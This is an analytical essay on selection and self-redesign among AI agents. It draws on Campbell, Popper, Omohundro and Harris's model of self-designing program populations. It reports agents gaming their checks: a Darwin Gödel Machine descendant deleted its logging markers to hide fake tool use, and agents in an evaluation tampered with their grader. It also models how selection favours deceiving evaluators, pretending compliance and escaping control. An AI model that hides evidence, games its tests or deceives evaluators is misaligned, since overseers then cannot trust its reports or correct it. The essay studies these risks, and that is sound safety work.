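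Real edits are less reliable. Rong He found that a typical Darwin Gödel Machine edit broke nearly as many tasks as it repaired. If a variant is equally likely to move towards the target or away from it, by up to half the distance either way, one variant adds only 0.09 to the adaptation rate, instead of 0.61. Three such variants add 0.64 if the evaluator can reliably pick the best. An agent can therefore improve quickly even if some variants make it worse, as long as it can produce several and the evaluator can tell which is best. Much of the improvement then comes from selection among variants inside the agent, and no agent in the outside population has to die out.

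Leaving mutation out of the model also makes selection alone look weaker than it is. Each tenfold reduction in the adapted lineage's starting share adds only about 28 generations. If mutation produced adapted agents at a rate of one in a million, selection would need about 200 generations from the time they appeared, as long as they didn't die out by chance at first. Selection could also spread intermediate behaviours, such as 0.45 and 0.50, before any agent reached 0.60. It would still be slower than learning in the worked case.

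Another assumption is that the environment changes once and then stays the same. If the best behaviour alternated between 0.40 and 0.60 every generation, a lineage that fully adopted whatever had just worked would always be one generation late and lose 0.081 each generation. A lineage that learned nothing and stayed at 0.50 would lose only 0.020.

*Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2026) tested this kind of case with simulated soft robots. All the robots learned to move during their lives. Some passed on the control settings they had learned, while others passed on only the settings they had inherited, with mutations. On rough ground that changed at random between generations, passing on learned settings still helped, because a good way of walking worked on most rough ground. When the robots had to travel left in one generation and right in the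 next, those that inherited learned settings did worse. The researchers then gave the robots a sensor that showed the required direction, and inheriting learned settings worked better again.

These experiments compare two kinds of inheritance in robots that all learn, so they don't test Lo and Zhao's figures. They show that inherited learning can lose its advantage when changes conflict and the agent can't predict them. An agent that could forecast its environment would be less exposed to this problem, as the robots were once they had the sensor.

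Lo and Zhao's comparison of growth also leaves out the resources that learning uses. They include the resources needed to draft variants when they work out how many an agent should draft, but they don't reduce the number of successors to account for them. Thomsen and Rasmussen (2023), in *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution*, simulated agents that had to gather resources in order to replicate. When they compared populations that each used a single strategy, inheriting learned traits worked best if learning used few resources or the environment changed fast. Agents that never learned did better if learning used many resources or the environment changed slowly.

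A small reduction in growth from learning can reverse the long-run result in Lo and Zhao's model too. Suppose that learning lowers the main lineage's growth by 0.01 a generation. Once the main lineage has almost reached 0.60, it has little left to gain from learning but still grows more slowly because of it, while the adapted lineage has no such reduction. The adapted lineage would then grow from 1 in 10,000 of the population to half in roughly 900 generations. An agent that noticed this could stop learning when it no longer helped, though it would then be unprepared for the next change.

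The last assumption, that an adapted lineage already exists, hardly matters when the evaluator is right, because learning works without it. But if the evaluator is wrong, the population can recover only if some agents already have the best behaviour and keep it while all the others follow the evaluator. If every developer improves its agents against the same flawed test, there may be no such agents for selection to favour.

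If developers use different flawed evaluators, selection can still act on the differences between the resulting agents. Suppose that half the population has settled at 0.55 and the other half at 0.50, because their evaluators had different targets. The first group loses about 0.015 less growth per generation, so it makes up 99% of the population after roughly 300 generations. The less mistaken evaluator becomes more common without anyone comparing the two, because the agents it guided leave more copies.

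## Where the agent's standard of choice comes from

Lo and Zhao's model gives the agent an evaluator but does not specify where the evaluator's target came from. Any agent that chooses among changes to itself needs a standard, such as a test score, a written instruction or a trained preference. If earlier selection produced that standard, the agent's choices may be less independent of selection than they seem. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar argument in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960).

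### Selection inside the head

Campbell thought that any gain in knowledge needs a way to produce variants, a consistent way to select among them and a way to preserve the ones selected. In thought, a person imagines several actions, rejects most of them and remembers the rest. Since the person has not yet acted, Campbell proposed that the selection uses inner criteria that stand in for death and survival. Pain, for example, stands in for serious injury, and animals have it because those without it left fewer descendants.

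Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, summarises Campbell's account and calls such a criterion a "vicarious selector". Knowledge that passed earlier trials stays in memory, and new ideas have to agree with it before the environment tests them. Selectors form a hierarchy, because a selector can itself vary and undergo selection. A taste for sweetness, for example, came from the survival of ancestors who had it. Someone with that taste learns which berries are good by trying them, and can then reject a recipe without cooking it.

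In a lecture at Cambridge in 1977, the philosopher Karl Popper said the advantage of this arrangement is that we can let our theories die in our stead. For example, a mountaineer who works out that a rope is too short gives up the plan instead of risking a fall.

Popper thought that language made this much more powerful. In *Three Worlds* (Popper, 1978), he argues that an unspoken thought is part of the person who has it, so that person can hardly criticise it. Once someone puts it into words, anybody can. He extends this to plans of action and computer programs. A stated theory also has consequences that its author has not noticed. For example, Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and only afterwards deduced from it the result that we now write as *E* = *mc*². Likewise, if an agent's standard is in writing, other people can criticise it, but it may have consequences that nobody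 foresaw.

Daniel Dennett arranged these ideas as a ladder of four kinds of creature, named after Darwin, Popper and the psychologists B. F. Skinner and Richard Gregory. Gregory studied how tools add to intelligence. The last column of the table gives a comparable software agent for each kind.

| Creature | How it finds good behaviour | Comparable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | It is born with fixed behaviour and dies if the behaviour is bad | A program that never changes |
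| Skinnerian | It tries actions and repeats those that bring a reward | An agent that experiments on its customers |
| Popperian | It tries actions in an inner model first | An agent that tests changes in a simulation |
| Gregorian | It also uses thinking tools, above all words, that others made | An agent that uses published methods and other people's tests |

Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, calls the four kinds of creature deliberate cartoons and describes animals that fall between them. A rat that becomes ill after eating a strange food will avoid the smell of that food. It does better than a pure Skinnerian creature because it learns from one bad experience, but it doesn't really understand poison, and an experimenter can easily trick it. Dennett thinks people also often reject a hypothesis because they dislike its "smell", before they have examined it. An agent's working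 standard may likewise include trained reactions that are not in its written goals.

Dennett also maintains that any account of intelligence has to include something like natural selection inside the mind, or it begs the question. If we explain a clever choice by pointing to a clever chooser, we still have to explain the chooser. Parts that generate and test options without understanding what they do would avoid this regress. This is a reason to look for selection inside the mind, but it does not show how much selection contributes to a particular choice.

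### One decision, step by step

Suppose an agent answers questions about insurance policies. It takes 12 seconds per answer on average and gets 2% of answers wrong. Its goal is to answer faster, so it drafts four changes to its own code and tests each one on last month's questions in an isolated copy of itself.

| Draft change | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Store the answers to common questions | 5 | 2% |
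| Use a smaller language model | 6 | 5% |
| Skip the final check | 4 | 9% |
| Fetch several documents at once | 7 | 2% |

The agent rejects every draft that gets more than 3% of answers wrong and installs the fastest remaining draft, which stores common answers. Three drafts have failed without any customer seeing them. If the agent had been unable to test drafts, it would have had to try them on customers, or rival agents would have tried them and some of those rivals would have lost their business.

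Campbell's account applies to the drafts as well as to the choice among them. The agent chose which lines to delete by using rough knowledge of what makes programs slow, which programmers had gained by trying many things and writing down what worked. The criteria also have a history. Users may have rated quick answers more highly while the developer was training the agent, and the company may have set the 3% limit after it lost contracts because an earlier version made more mistakes. The limit would then be a proxy for the loss of contracts.

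A stand-in is reliable only while the conditions that produced it continue. Next month the insurer changes its flood cover, and some of the stored answers become wrong. Last month's questions could not have revealed this. Customers discover the errors and some leave, so the agent faces outside selection again. On Campbell's account, inner tests spare the agent most outside trials, but not all of them.

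We can examine each of a real agent's criteria by asking what it stands in for, what produced it and when it would mislead. The answers for the insurance agent follow.

| Criterion | Stands in for | Produced by | Misleads when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast answers | Customers' satisfaction | Ratings during training | Customers would rather wait for a fuller answer |
| At most 3% wrong | Keeping contracts | An earlier version's failure | The few errors are very expensive ones |
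| Good results on last month's questions | Good results next month | The developer's habit of testing on old data | Policies or questions change |

### Whether the drafts are blind

A developer might object that she took the 3% limit from a contract, and that no selection was involved. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation* answers this kind of objection by arguing that people do have expectations about what will solve a practical problem, but that those expectations came from earlier trial and error. The insurer's lawyers, for instance, may have learned from bad contracts to put a limit on errors.

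But we can tell such a story about any criterion. *Without Miracles*, a book that defends selection theories of knowledge, admits that one can phrase Campbell's theory so that it is true by definition, but adds that this would not make it false and that a more testable version is possible. For agents, such a version would predict that when an agent applies a useful criterion, the records of its training and earlier edits contain trials that could have produced that criterion. A criterion that worked well from the start, with no such trials behind it or behind the knowledge it drew on, would count against the theory.

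Much of the dispute is about the word "blind". Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three meanings. Variation is *random* if every variant is equally likely. It is *undirected* if it is blind in the biologists' sense, the sense used so far. It is *unjustified* if nobody knows beforehand whether the variant is worth having. Campbell said in 1974 that by "blind" he meant unjustified.

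The insurance agent's drafts were directed, because it proposed changes that it expected to save time. They were also unjustified, because it had to test them. Campbell could therefore call them blind, but a biologist would not. Kronfeldner prefers the biologists' meaning, because an analogy with biology is worth little if we adjust the definition to make it fit. She examines three attempts to save the analogy and concludes that all fail.

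She also gives a reason to doubt that all guidance comes from the past. Earlier evolution limits which variants can arise, so an animal with half a wing is unlikely to grow an arm in the same place. Biologists accept such limits and still call mutation undirected. Directed variation is different because it responds to present conditions. The insurance agent used old knowledge about slow programs, but it also responded to present conditions by reading its own logs to see where the 12 seconds went. It may have learned to read logs through earlier trials, but those trials could not have shown what these logs would contain.

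Kronfeldner is right that the drafts are directed, but Campbell's point about standards still holds. An agent that cannot tell beforehand which draft is best needs a criterion for choosing, however well directed the drafts are.

The criterion contributes more in some cases than in others. In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, Simonton (2013) blames the long controversy over Campbell's theory on both sides' failure to define "creativity" and "blindness". He describes an idea by how likely the thinker was to produce it, how useful it proves to be, and how much the thinker already knew about its usefulness. A routine repair scores high on all three, so testing it adds little. Testing matters most when an agent produces an unusual design and has no idea whether it will work.

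To show that selection produced an agent's design, we would need to know which drafts the agent compared and why it kept the one it did. An untidy series of drafts is not evidence of selection, because a design log can jump from idea to idea for many reasons. Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* became a test case because successive sketches did not steadily approach the final painting. Gabora (2011), in *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity*, objects that Darwin's theory explains adaptation, not a lack of similarity between one sketch and the next.

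### Explanations that go beyond past trials

The physicist David Deutsch would object to treating the agent's knowledge as a store of past successes. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people make progress by guessing explanations and criticising them. Unlike random mutations, these guesses can be constructed for a purpose. A good explanation is hard to vary because each part helps account for what it explains. The Greek myth that winter comes when Persephone goes down to the underworld would explain winter equally well with a different goddess or a different bargain. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is harder to alter. We can also infer from it that the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere, even if we have never been there.

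An agent can also choose changes by reasoning about what would happen, which is a serious objection to the idea that it only applies what worked before. Suppose the insurance agent understands that stored answers go wrong when the facts behind them change. It can then attach an expiry date to each answer, even though no earlier version lost a customer because of an outdated one. It can also think through designs that would fail if built, and use one as a step towards a design that works. Natural selection cannot use failed designs as steps, because every organism in a line of descent has to survive long enough to reproduce.

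Deutsch is less opposed to Campbell than this suggests. He follows Popper in holding that knowledge grows through conjecture and criticism, which is still a process of producing variants and rejecting most of them. His argument shows that the variants need not be random and that the resulting knowledge can apply far beyond the cases that prompted it.

An agent can learn from an explanation what a change will do, but whether it should want the result is a separate question. Two agents could agree on every fact about stored answers, yet one might install them to save time and the other might refuse because a few customers will receive wrong advice. Deutsch thinks criticism can improve moral ideas too, so he would not treat the agent's values as fixed. But an agent criticises its values using other values and beliefs it already has, so their history is still relevant.

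### Why origin does not settle use

Even if selection produced a standard, it need not serve reproduction now. Selection gave human beings sexual desire and affection for infants, and for most of human history these were enough to produce descendants. Many people today use contraception to satisfy sexual desire without conceiving, and they are not making a mistake by their own standards. Selection favoured this desire because it usually led to children, but it is not a desire to have as many descendants as possible.

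The same holds for software. A developer may train an agent on users' ratings and end up with one that cares about something that merely correlated with high ratings, such as sounding confident. We cannot predict what the agent will do when confidence and high ratings no longer go together just from knowing that ratings shaped it.

The contraception example therefore refutes the claim that creatures shaped by selection must always act to spread themselves, but it does not show that selection has stopped. Suppose that one adult in ten wants a large family, and that couples who want one have three children on average while all other couples average 1.6. If children always take after their parents, the first group is multiplied by 1.5 each generation and the rest by 0.8. The share who want large families then rises from 10% to 58% in four generations, even though nobody changes their mind about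 contraception.

But children do not always share their parents' preferences. If about 47% or more of those from large families came to prefer small ones, and nobody switched the other way, the preference for large families would decline even though people who held it had more children. So a standard that reduces the number of descendants can last if it spreads by persuasion. Whether it survives competition between agents also depends on how they grow and what they compete for. Selection acts on the standard as long as descendants tend to inherit it, and agents have an unusual reason to ensure that they do.

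### Why an agent would keep its goals

An agent judges a possible change to itself by the goals it has now, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Suppose an agent values books and is considering a change that would make it enjoy burning them. It predicts that it would then destroy its collection, and because it still values books, it refuses the change. The changed agent would be pleased, but it doesn't exist yet when the choice is made. The argument works for almost any goal, and it doesn't require the agent to value its goals for their own sake.

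Omohundro recognised exceptions in which an agent might change its goals. It might value having a different goal, or drop part of its goals if storing them used too many resources. It might also adopt a desire for revenge and show this to its enemies so that they believe its threats. In each case the agent still uses its present goals to decide whether to change them.

The argument depends on the agent being able to tell what a change will do to its goals. Current agents built on language models can seldom do this reliably, because many of their preferences come from training and are not written anywhere the agent can read. If each new version has a 1% chance of accidentally losing its standard of choice, the chance that the standard lasts through 69 versions is about one half. If the chance of loss is 0.01%, it is over 99%. A more capable agent would probably preserve its goals better, because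 it would make fewer such mistakes and could check its successors.

Goal preservation supports the claim that an agent can escape selection, because it stops a lineage from drifting towards whatever spreads best. A lineage that started out valuing honesty would still value it after many redesigns. But goal preservation also makes heredity accurate, which helps selection among lineages work better.

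In the contract-work example, lax agents left ten copies for every nine left by strict ones. Suppose that some new copies fail to keep their parent's standard and instead take the lax or the strict one at random, with equal chances.

| New copies that take a standard at random | Share of lax agents in the long run |
|---|---|
| All | 50% |
| One in five | 60% |
| One in a hundred | 95% |
| None | Approaches 100% |

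The lax agents' faster copying has no lasting effect when all copies pick at random, but if every agent preserves its standard perfectly, the lax standard takes over almost completely, as in the original example.

Goal preservation would also protect a wrong standard from correction, and Lo and Zhao proved that more search would not correct it either. An agent that understood its standard might be wrong could let people revise it, but only if its present goals gave it a reason to.

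### A perfect score without the improvement

An agent can leave its standard unchanged and still defeat the standard's purpose. In an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents sometimes faked using a tool by writing out what looked like test results, although they had never run the tests. They later treated those results as real.

Zhang and colleagues tried to have the system cure this fault. They added a score for not making up tool use, and a checking function that detected made-up tool use from special markers in the agent's logs. They told the agents not to change the markers, but one descendant got a perfect score by removing the code that logged them. The checking function no longer had the evidence it needed, even though the agent was still making up tool use.

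The developers wanted truthful reports. The checking function stood in for their judgement and used the markers as evidence. It was as if the agent in the insurance example had found a change that passed the test on last month's questions by altering the questions. The score's definition stayed the same, but the score no longer measured what the developers cared about. Preserving a goal therefore requires preserving both its wording and its connection to the evidence that it has been met.

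It is unclear whether the agent meant to deceive anyone, but the result would be the same either way. A language model may have proposed the edit simply to tidy the logs. Once the edit raised the score, the evaluator could not distinguish it from a real repair, and the system would tend to build on it.

Omohundro describes an older case from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. Eurisko rated its own rules partly by what they had helped to discover. One rule searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of their proposers, so it received an excellent rating without contributing anything. Lo and Zhao mention related findings, including that optimising harder against a learned measure of quality can widen the gap between measured and true quality. Such cases are a reason to expect the problem whenever a system searches hard and can influence its own measurements.

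Omohundro expected a sufficiently thoughtful agent to guard against this. An agent that wanted truthful reports would see that removing the markers does not make any report more truthful, and would reject the change. The Darwin Gödel Machine gave its agents little chance to act on such a judgement, because which of them had descendants depended largely on their scores. Whether an agent protects the purpose of its standard or only the score depends on which of the two it values.

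Developers can make this failure harder by recording tool use outside the code the agent can edit. The agent could still look for other weaknesses in the test, so someone also has to read the changes. Zhang and colleagues found the missing markers because the system kept a record of every modification, so people who had not written the edit could criticise it.

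## What happens to a population of programs that design their successors

When many programs design successors, each by its own standard, some designs multiply and others disappear. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris published a mathematical model of such a population in April 2026. In the model, a program's code fixes the probability of each successor it might design. People can't alter these probabilities, but they decide how much computing power each program's successors receive, and this amount is the program's fitness. If 100 copies of a program have a fitness of 1.5 and design a successor B 30% of the time, the next generation will contain 100 × 1.5 × 0.3 = 45 copies of B.

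The theorems hold whoever sets the fitness, so they would also apply to programs that earned their own computing time. No existing system fully matches the model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company, which makes the Claude models, delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, but that no system yet designs and develops its own successor without human help.

### Why the theory of random mutation does not carry over

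The standard biological model has a finite number of genetic types, and its mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. Selection makes the fitter types more common while mutation keeps turning some of them into less fit ones, and the population settles into a stable mixture in which the two effects balance.

Even there, the fittest type doesn't always win. Harris gives a formula for the growth of a population whose fitness has a single peak. With two heritable traits, if the peak has a fitness of 4 but is only as wide as a typical mutation, most offspring land well below the top, and the population grows by a factor of 1.53 per generation. If the peak is half as high but ten times as wide, the population grows by a factor of 1.81. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

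Self-design breaks the assumptions behind the stable mixture. One round of redesign can produce a program that has little in common with its parent, and the reverse step need not be equally likely. The number of possible programs is also practically infinite. A terabyte of memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of eight trillion programs, nearly all of which would crash or do nothing. Harris therefore replaces the random walk among types with an endless tree of designs. Each program is a branching point, its possible successors are the branches, and no path returns to an earlier point. An exact copy counts as a new point with the same fitness. Because the population can't return to earlier points, there is no reason to expect a stable mixture.

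### How fast a lineage grows

A very fit program can still have a lineage that disappears. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and its descendants have a fitness of 1.1. After one generation A's lineage is three times as large as B's, but from the thirteenth generation on B's is larger, and the gap keeps widening.

Harris measures this with the *lineage exponent*, the long-run average factor by which a program's descendants, taken together, multiply each generation. If *Z*(*s*) is the size of the lineage after *s* generations, starting from one copy, the exponent is the limit of *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* grows. It is 1 for A and 1.1 for B. For some lineages this limit doesn't exist, and Harris then uses upper and lower limits.

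A lineage's long-run growth rate is the geometric mean, across generations, of the arithmetic mean fitness of its members in each generation. If every member's fitness alternates between 2 and 0.5 from one generation to the next, the lineage doubles and then halves, so it has no long-run growth. If half of its members have a fitness of 2 and half 0.5 in every generation, it grows by a factor of 1.25 per generation. Mixing the two within each generation helps for the same reason as in Lo and Zhao's model.

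A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage already includes everything the descendant's lineage will ever contain. Harris illustrates this with a tree in which every program is equally likely to design a fitter successor or a less fit one. The first program has a fitness of 1. The first change is worth half a point either way, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. After two generations there are four designs:

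| Changes so far | Fitness now | Lineage exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Up, up | 1.75 | 2.0 |
| Up, down | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Down, up | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Down, down | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Each program's exponent equals the fitness that its best descendants approach. The first program's exponent is 2, and only programs that have never made a downward change still have it. A lineage that makes one such change may keep growing, but its share of the population eventually falls towards zero.

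In this model, selection acts on how well programs design their successors. A program whose successors are good designers has a high exponent even if its own fitness is modest. This supports part of the claim that intelligence changes evolution, because skill at design can matter more than present success, but selection still favors that skill.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured something similar in real coding agents. They pool the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent passes 6 out of 10 tests and its three offspring pass 3 each, while another passes 4 and its three offspring pass 6 each. The pooled scores are 15 and 22 out of 40, so the system would tend to build on the second agent, even though the first scored higher itself.

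Two earlier systems picked parents using scores that correlated only weakly with the later gains of an agent's lineage (0.27 to 0.44 on two benchmarks). The pooled scores correlated at 0.78 and 0.63, though some of this advantage may come from pooling more tests, which makes a score less noisy. On SWE-bench, the new system's best agent solved 56.7% of the tasks, against 53.3% and 50.0% for the earlier systems. These figures measure test scores, not growth, but they show that an agent's own success can be a poor guide to what its descendants will do.

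### When one lineage takes over

Harris proves that if a population consists of two groups with different exponents, the share of the group with the higher exponent approaches 100%. (If the exponents don't settle, the faster group's lower limit has to exceed the slower group's upper limit.) If the exponents are 1.0 and 1.1, for example, we can choose two growth factors between them, such as 1.05 and 1.08. After enough generations, the slower group is smaller than 1.05^*t* and the faster one is larger than 1.08^*t*, so the ratio of slower to faster is below (1.05/1.08)^*t*, which shrinks towards zero. A head start for the slower group can't prevent this, because it multiplies the ratio only once, while the difference in growth multiplies it in every generation.

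Two lineages with equal exponents can have different fates. One might have a constant fitness of 1 while the other's is 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. Both exponents are 1, but the second lineage keeps shrinking and dies out.

The calculation is simplest for *locked* copies, which only ever produce further identical copies of themselves. A locked lineage's exponent is just its fitness. Suppose two locked lineages have fitnesses of 1.00 and 1.02, and the fitter one starts with 1% of the population:

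| Generation | Share of the fitter lineage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 121 | 10% |
| 232 | 50% |
| 343 | 90% |
| 464 | 99% |

The ratio between the two lineages has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. At 2% per generation, this takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.02, or about 464 generations. With an advantage of 10% it would take about 96 generations, and with 0.1% about 9,200. If the programs copy themselves once a day, a 2% advantage, too small for most customers to notice, takes a lineage from 1% to 99% of the population in about fifteen months.

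The result changes if the slower lineage can still redesign itself. Suppose that after 100 generations it finds a design with a fitness of 1.03 and switches to it entirely. The other lineage has reached only 7% of the population by then, and its share starts to fall. The slower lineage had an exponent of 1.03 all along, although anyone comparing the two during those 100 generations would have judged it less fit.

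### When fitness rises and when it doesn't

The model doesn't guarantee that a population of intelligent designers will keep getting fitter. Harris's counterexample is a single line of programs, each with only one possible successor. Their fitnesses could fall towards zero as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Every program in a generation is identical, so the selection term of the Price equation is zero and nothing opposes the decline.

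Harris finds the example of a clever program designing worse successors counterintuitive, but notes that a temporary loss may be a necessary step towards a better design. Designers also make mistakes, as the Darwin Gödel Machine often did.

One remedy is to require that every program has some fixed minimum chance of leaving a successor at least as fit as itself. This gives only a weak guarantee. If the chance is 10% and the highest reachable fitness is 5, the long-run average growth factor is at least 0.5, a bound that counts only the successors that are no worse than their parents. Average fitness may still swing forever.

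Locking gives a much stronger result. Harris assumes that every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a locked copy of itself, and that no reachable program exceeds some highest fitness. He proves that almost the entire population ends up close to that highest fitness and that locked copies take over.

Suppose that the highest reachable fitness is 2 and the chance of locking is 1%. Even if unlocked programs with a fitness of 2 design only successors as good as themselves, 1% of those successors are locked, so the unlocked group multiplies by at most 1.98 each generation, while locked programs with the same fitness double. If the whole population starts unlocked at a fitness of 2, half of it is locked after 69 generations and 99% after about 458. Programs with lower fitness fall behind still faster.

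A population of programs that choose their own changes can end up consisting almost entirely of programs that never change. A small and shrinking share may continue to design their successors, and the latest improvements still come from this deliberate design. In one of Harris's examples, the designing line gets ever closer to the maximum without reaching it, and leaves locked copies of each new version.

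This outcome depends on a locked copy keeping its fitness forever. If customers' needs change or a rival learns to exploit the locked copy, it loses its advantage while other programs adapt. Locking also goes further than the goal preservation that Omohundro expects, because an agent that keeps its values may still improve its methods, while Harris's locked copies can change neither. Harris leaves open how much of the result would still hold if descendants preserved only part of the original.

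If there is no highest fitness, the population need not concentrate at high fitness levels. Suppose that each designer is a thousand times fitter than the one before, and that 10% of its offspring go into a locked lineage, 1% become the next designer, and 89% are useless programs with a fitness of zero. Each designer's offspring then far outnumber those of all earlier programs, so about 88% of the population is useless in every generation. Average fitness nevertheless rises without limit. Harris proves that average fitness must reach ever higher peaks when fitness is unbounded, but he doesn't know whether it can keep dropping back to low levels between them.

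Although finite computers cannot support unlimited growth, a long run of very large improvements could produce the same pattern for as long as it lasted, because population shares depend only on relative fitness. Failed designs might therefore keep reappearing in large numbers during a period of rapid progress.

High fitness helps people only if the resources go to programs that are useful to them. Harris shows that if a program's expected usefulness depends smoothly on its fitness and is bounded above and below, the population's average usefulness settles at the expected usefulness of the fittest programs. This result can fail if there is no limit on the harm a program can do. If one program in a million causes a loss of 10 million and every other program brings a gain of 1, the average is about −9. The average recovers as such harmful programs become rarer, unless the harm each can do grows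 as fast as their share of the population falls.

### Why selection rewards deception

The most worrying result concerns programs whose resources depend on what people think of them. Harris assumes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it, and that the program's design changes the two independently. With locked copies and a limit on fitness, the population then reaches the highest possible total. The total is highest only when both parts are, so selection drives both capability and deception to their maximum.

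The example of the two locked lineages shows that a little deception is enough. If both have a capability worth 1.00 and one gains another 0.02 by misleading its evaluators, that lineage grows from 1% to 99% of the population in 464 generations. Deception here, like selfishness in Hendrycks's sense, requires no motive, only inherited behaviour that makes evaluators rate the program above its real worth.

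The assumption that capability and deception are independent is questionable. If work on appearances takes time away from real work, the programs with the highest total may not deceive. For example, if every 0.01 gained by deception reduced capability by 0.02, honest programs would win. People may also catch deceivers and cut their resources.

Lo and Zhao include such losses in their model of humans and AI. A self-directed program uses all its resources to copy itself, while a compliant one gives up 10% of its growth to help people. A third type gives up 15% to look compliant without helping, and a fourth gives up 20% to copy itself where people have no control. People penalise programs they judge to be self-directed, but they misjudge one in ten compliant programs and one in ten openly self-directed ones. The table shows growth relative to an unpenalised self-directed program.

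| Successors lost to the penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping | Grows fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Pretending |

Compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A harsher penalty favours pretence, because evaluators sometimes penalise compliant programs by mistake but never penalise pretenders. Reducing these errors would help compliance more than raising the penalty. If evaluators misjudged only one program in twenty, Lo and Zhao's formulas imply that any penalty above about 11% would favour compliance. The figures are illustrative, and the result depends on pretence slowing a program's growth more than real compliance does. If it slowed growth less, pretenders would grow faster than compliant programs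 at any penalty.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated selection on test scores. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and every belief has a test score and a real value to the world. Models with better scores leave more copies. When score and value were unrelated, the share of beliefs that scored well but did harm rose from an expected 25% at the start to about 35% at the end. When score and value matched perfectly, no such beliefs remained. Stronger selection had little effect on the final share.

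In further simulations, Eicher drew the beliefs from a beneficial, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. When only a tenth of them came from the deceptive cluster, 32% of the beliefs in the final population scored well but did harm. Comparing the two figures overstates the rise, because the 32% also includes harmful beliefs from the other two clusters. The simulations support the view that selection on a score spreads whatever raises the score, but they contain no agents that design anything.

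*Evolving Deception* (2026) studies language-model agents that revise themselves while competing in a bidding game. It reports that competition makes deceptive strategies appear, intensify and stabilise. A bidding game can reward bluffing directly, so this is better evidence about competition between agents than about evaluation by humans.

### Objective tests and their cost

Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined computational task instead of by human judgement. A program would then gain nothing by impressing people, so selection would no longer favour skill at deceiving them. He presents this conclusion as provisional and acknowledges that programs could still reward hack, or get a high score without doing what the task was meant to test.

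The proof of the deception result doesn't depend on what the second part of fitness is, so the problem extends beyond deception. If a program can raise its score by gaming the test as well as by being capable, and the two contributions add independently, selection maximises gaming too. An objective test that can be gamed therefore replaces selection for deception with selection for gaming.

Agents have already gamed their evaluations. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent defeated an automatic check by removing its logging markers. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 helped break into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face.

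There is still a case for Harris's proposal. A deceptive program fools the same people who would have to notice that something is wrong, but when a program games a test, those people can still find the trick and fix the test. This works best where cheating is hard and checking is easy, as with mathematical proofs, which a computer can verify line by line.

Selection works badly for traits that no test measures. If two programs solve the same number of problems, but one would also give a customer dangerous advice, selection on problems solved favors neither. A developer could add a human reviewer who can reject dangerous programs, but a program that fooled the reviewer would keep its resources, so selection would again favor deception.

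Tests also become less effective as programs adapt to them. In Eicher's most complex simulations, only a combination of better evaluators, changing tests and mutation significantly reduced deception while keeping scores high. Harris's model has no such arms race between programs and tests, because each program's fitness does not depend on what the other programs do.

### What the model leaves out

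Treating each program's fitness as fixed is a serious simplification. Suppose that program A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each program's fitness then depends on how common the others are, so nobody could calculate A's lineage exponent without knowing how common B and C will be.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied programs designed to respond to their rivals in Core War, a game in which small programs called warriors share one computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, a language model wrote and revised warriors until it had one that did well against all the earlier winners. Between them, the warriors produced in a single round could defeat or match 283 of 294 human-made warriors, but a typical one defeated only about 28%. Over many rounds, the warriors did better against human-made opponents they had not faced before.

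Separate runs also produced warriors that behaved more and more alike, so competition in this game was strong enough to reduce the differences between independently designed lineages. This is only weak evidence against the idea that design by an intelligent agent frees a lineage from what competition rewards, because the warriors had no aim except survival and the language model was instructed to make them win. Agents with other aims might not converge.

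Harris also leaves out communication, so his programs can't form coalitions, agree to limit their growth, or warn each other about an evaluator. They also can't merge their code or borrow useful parts from each other, because the branches of the tree never rejoin. AI companies do borrow from each other, so lineage exponents are less useful for predicting which of their models' traits will last.

Harris's model also leaves out strategy. Each program's design probabilities are fixed, so it can't change its plans when its lineage starts to fall behind others or when people change how they allocate resources. A program that foresaw the competition might design faster-growing successors for the sake of something else it valued, but the model can't represent that decision.

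## Whether agents that value something other than spreading are displaced

Unlike the programs in Harris's model, an agent that foresaw competition could grow as fast as its rivals now and pursue its own ends later. If this strategy works, a lineage can keep its independence of outcome even while it has rivals. If it doesn't, agents that value only spreading will gradually displace those that value anything else.

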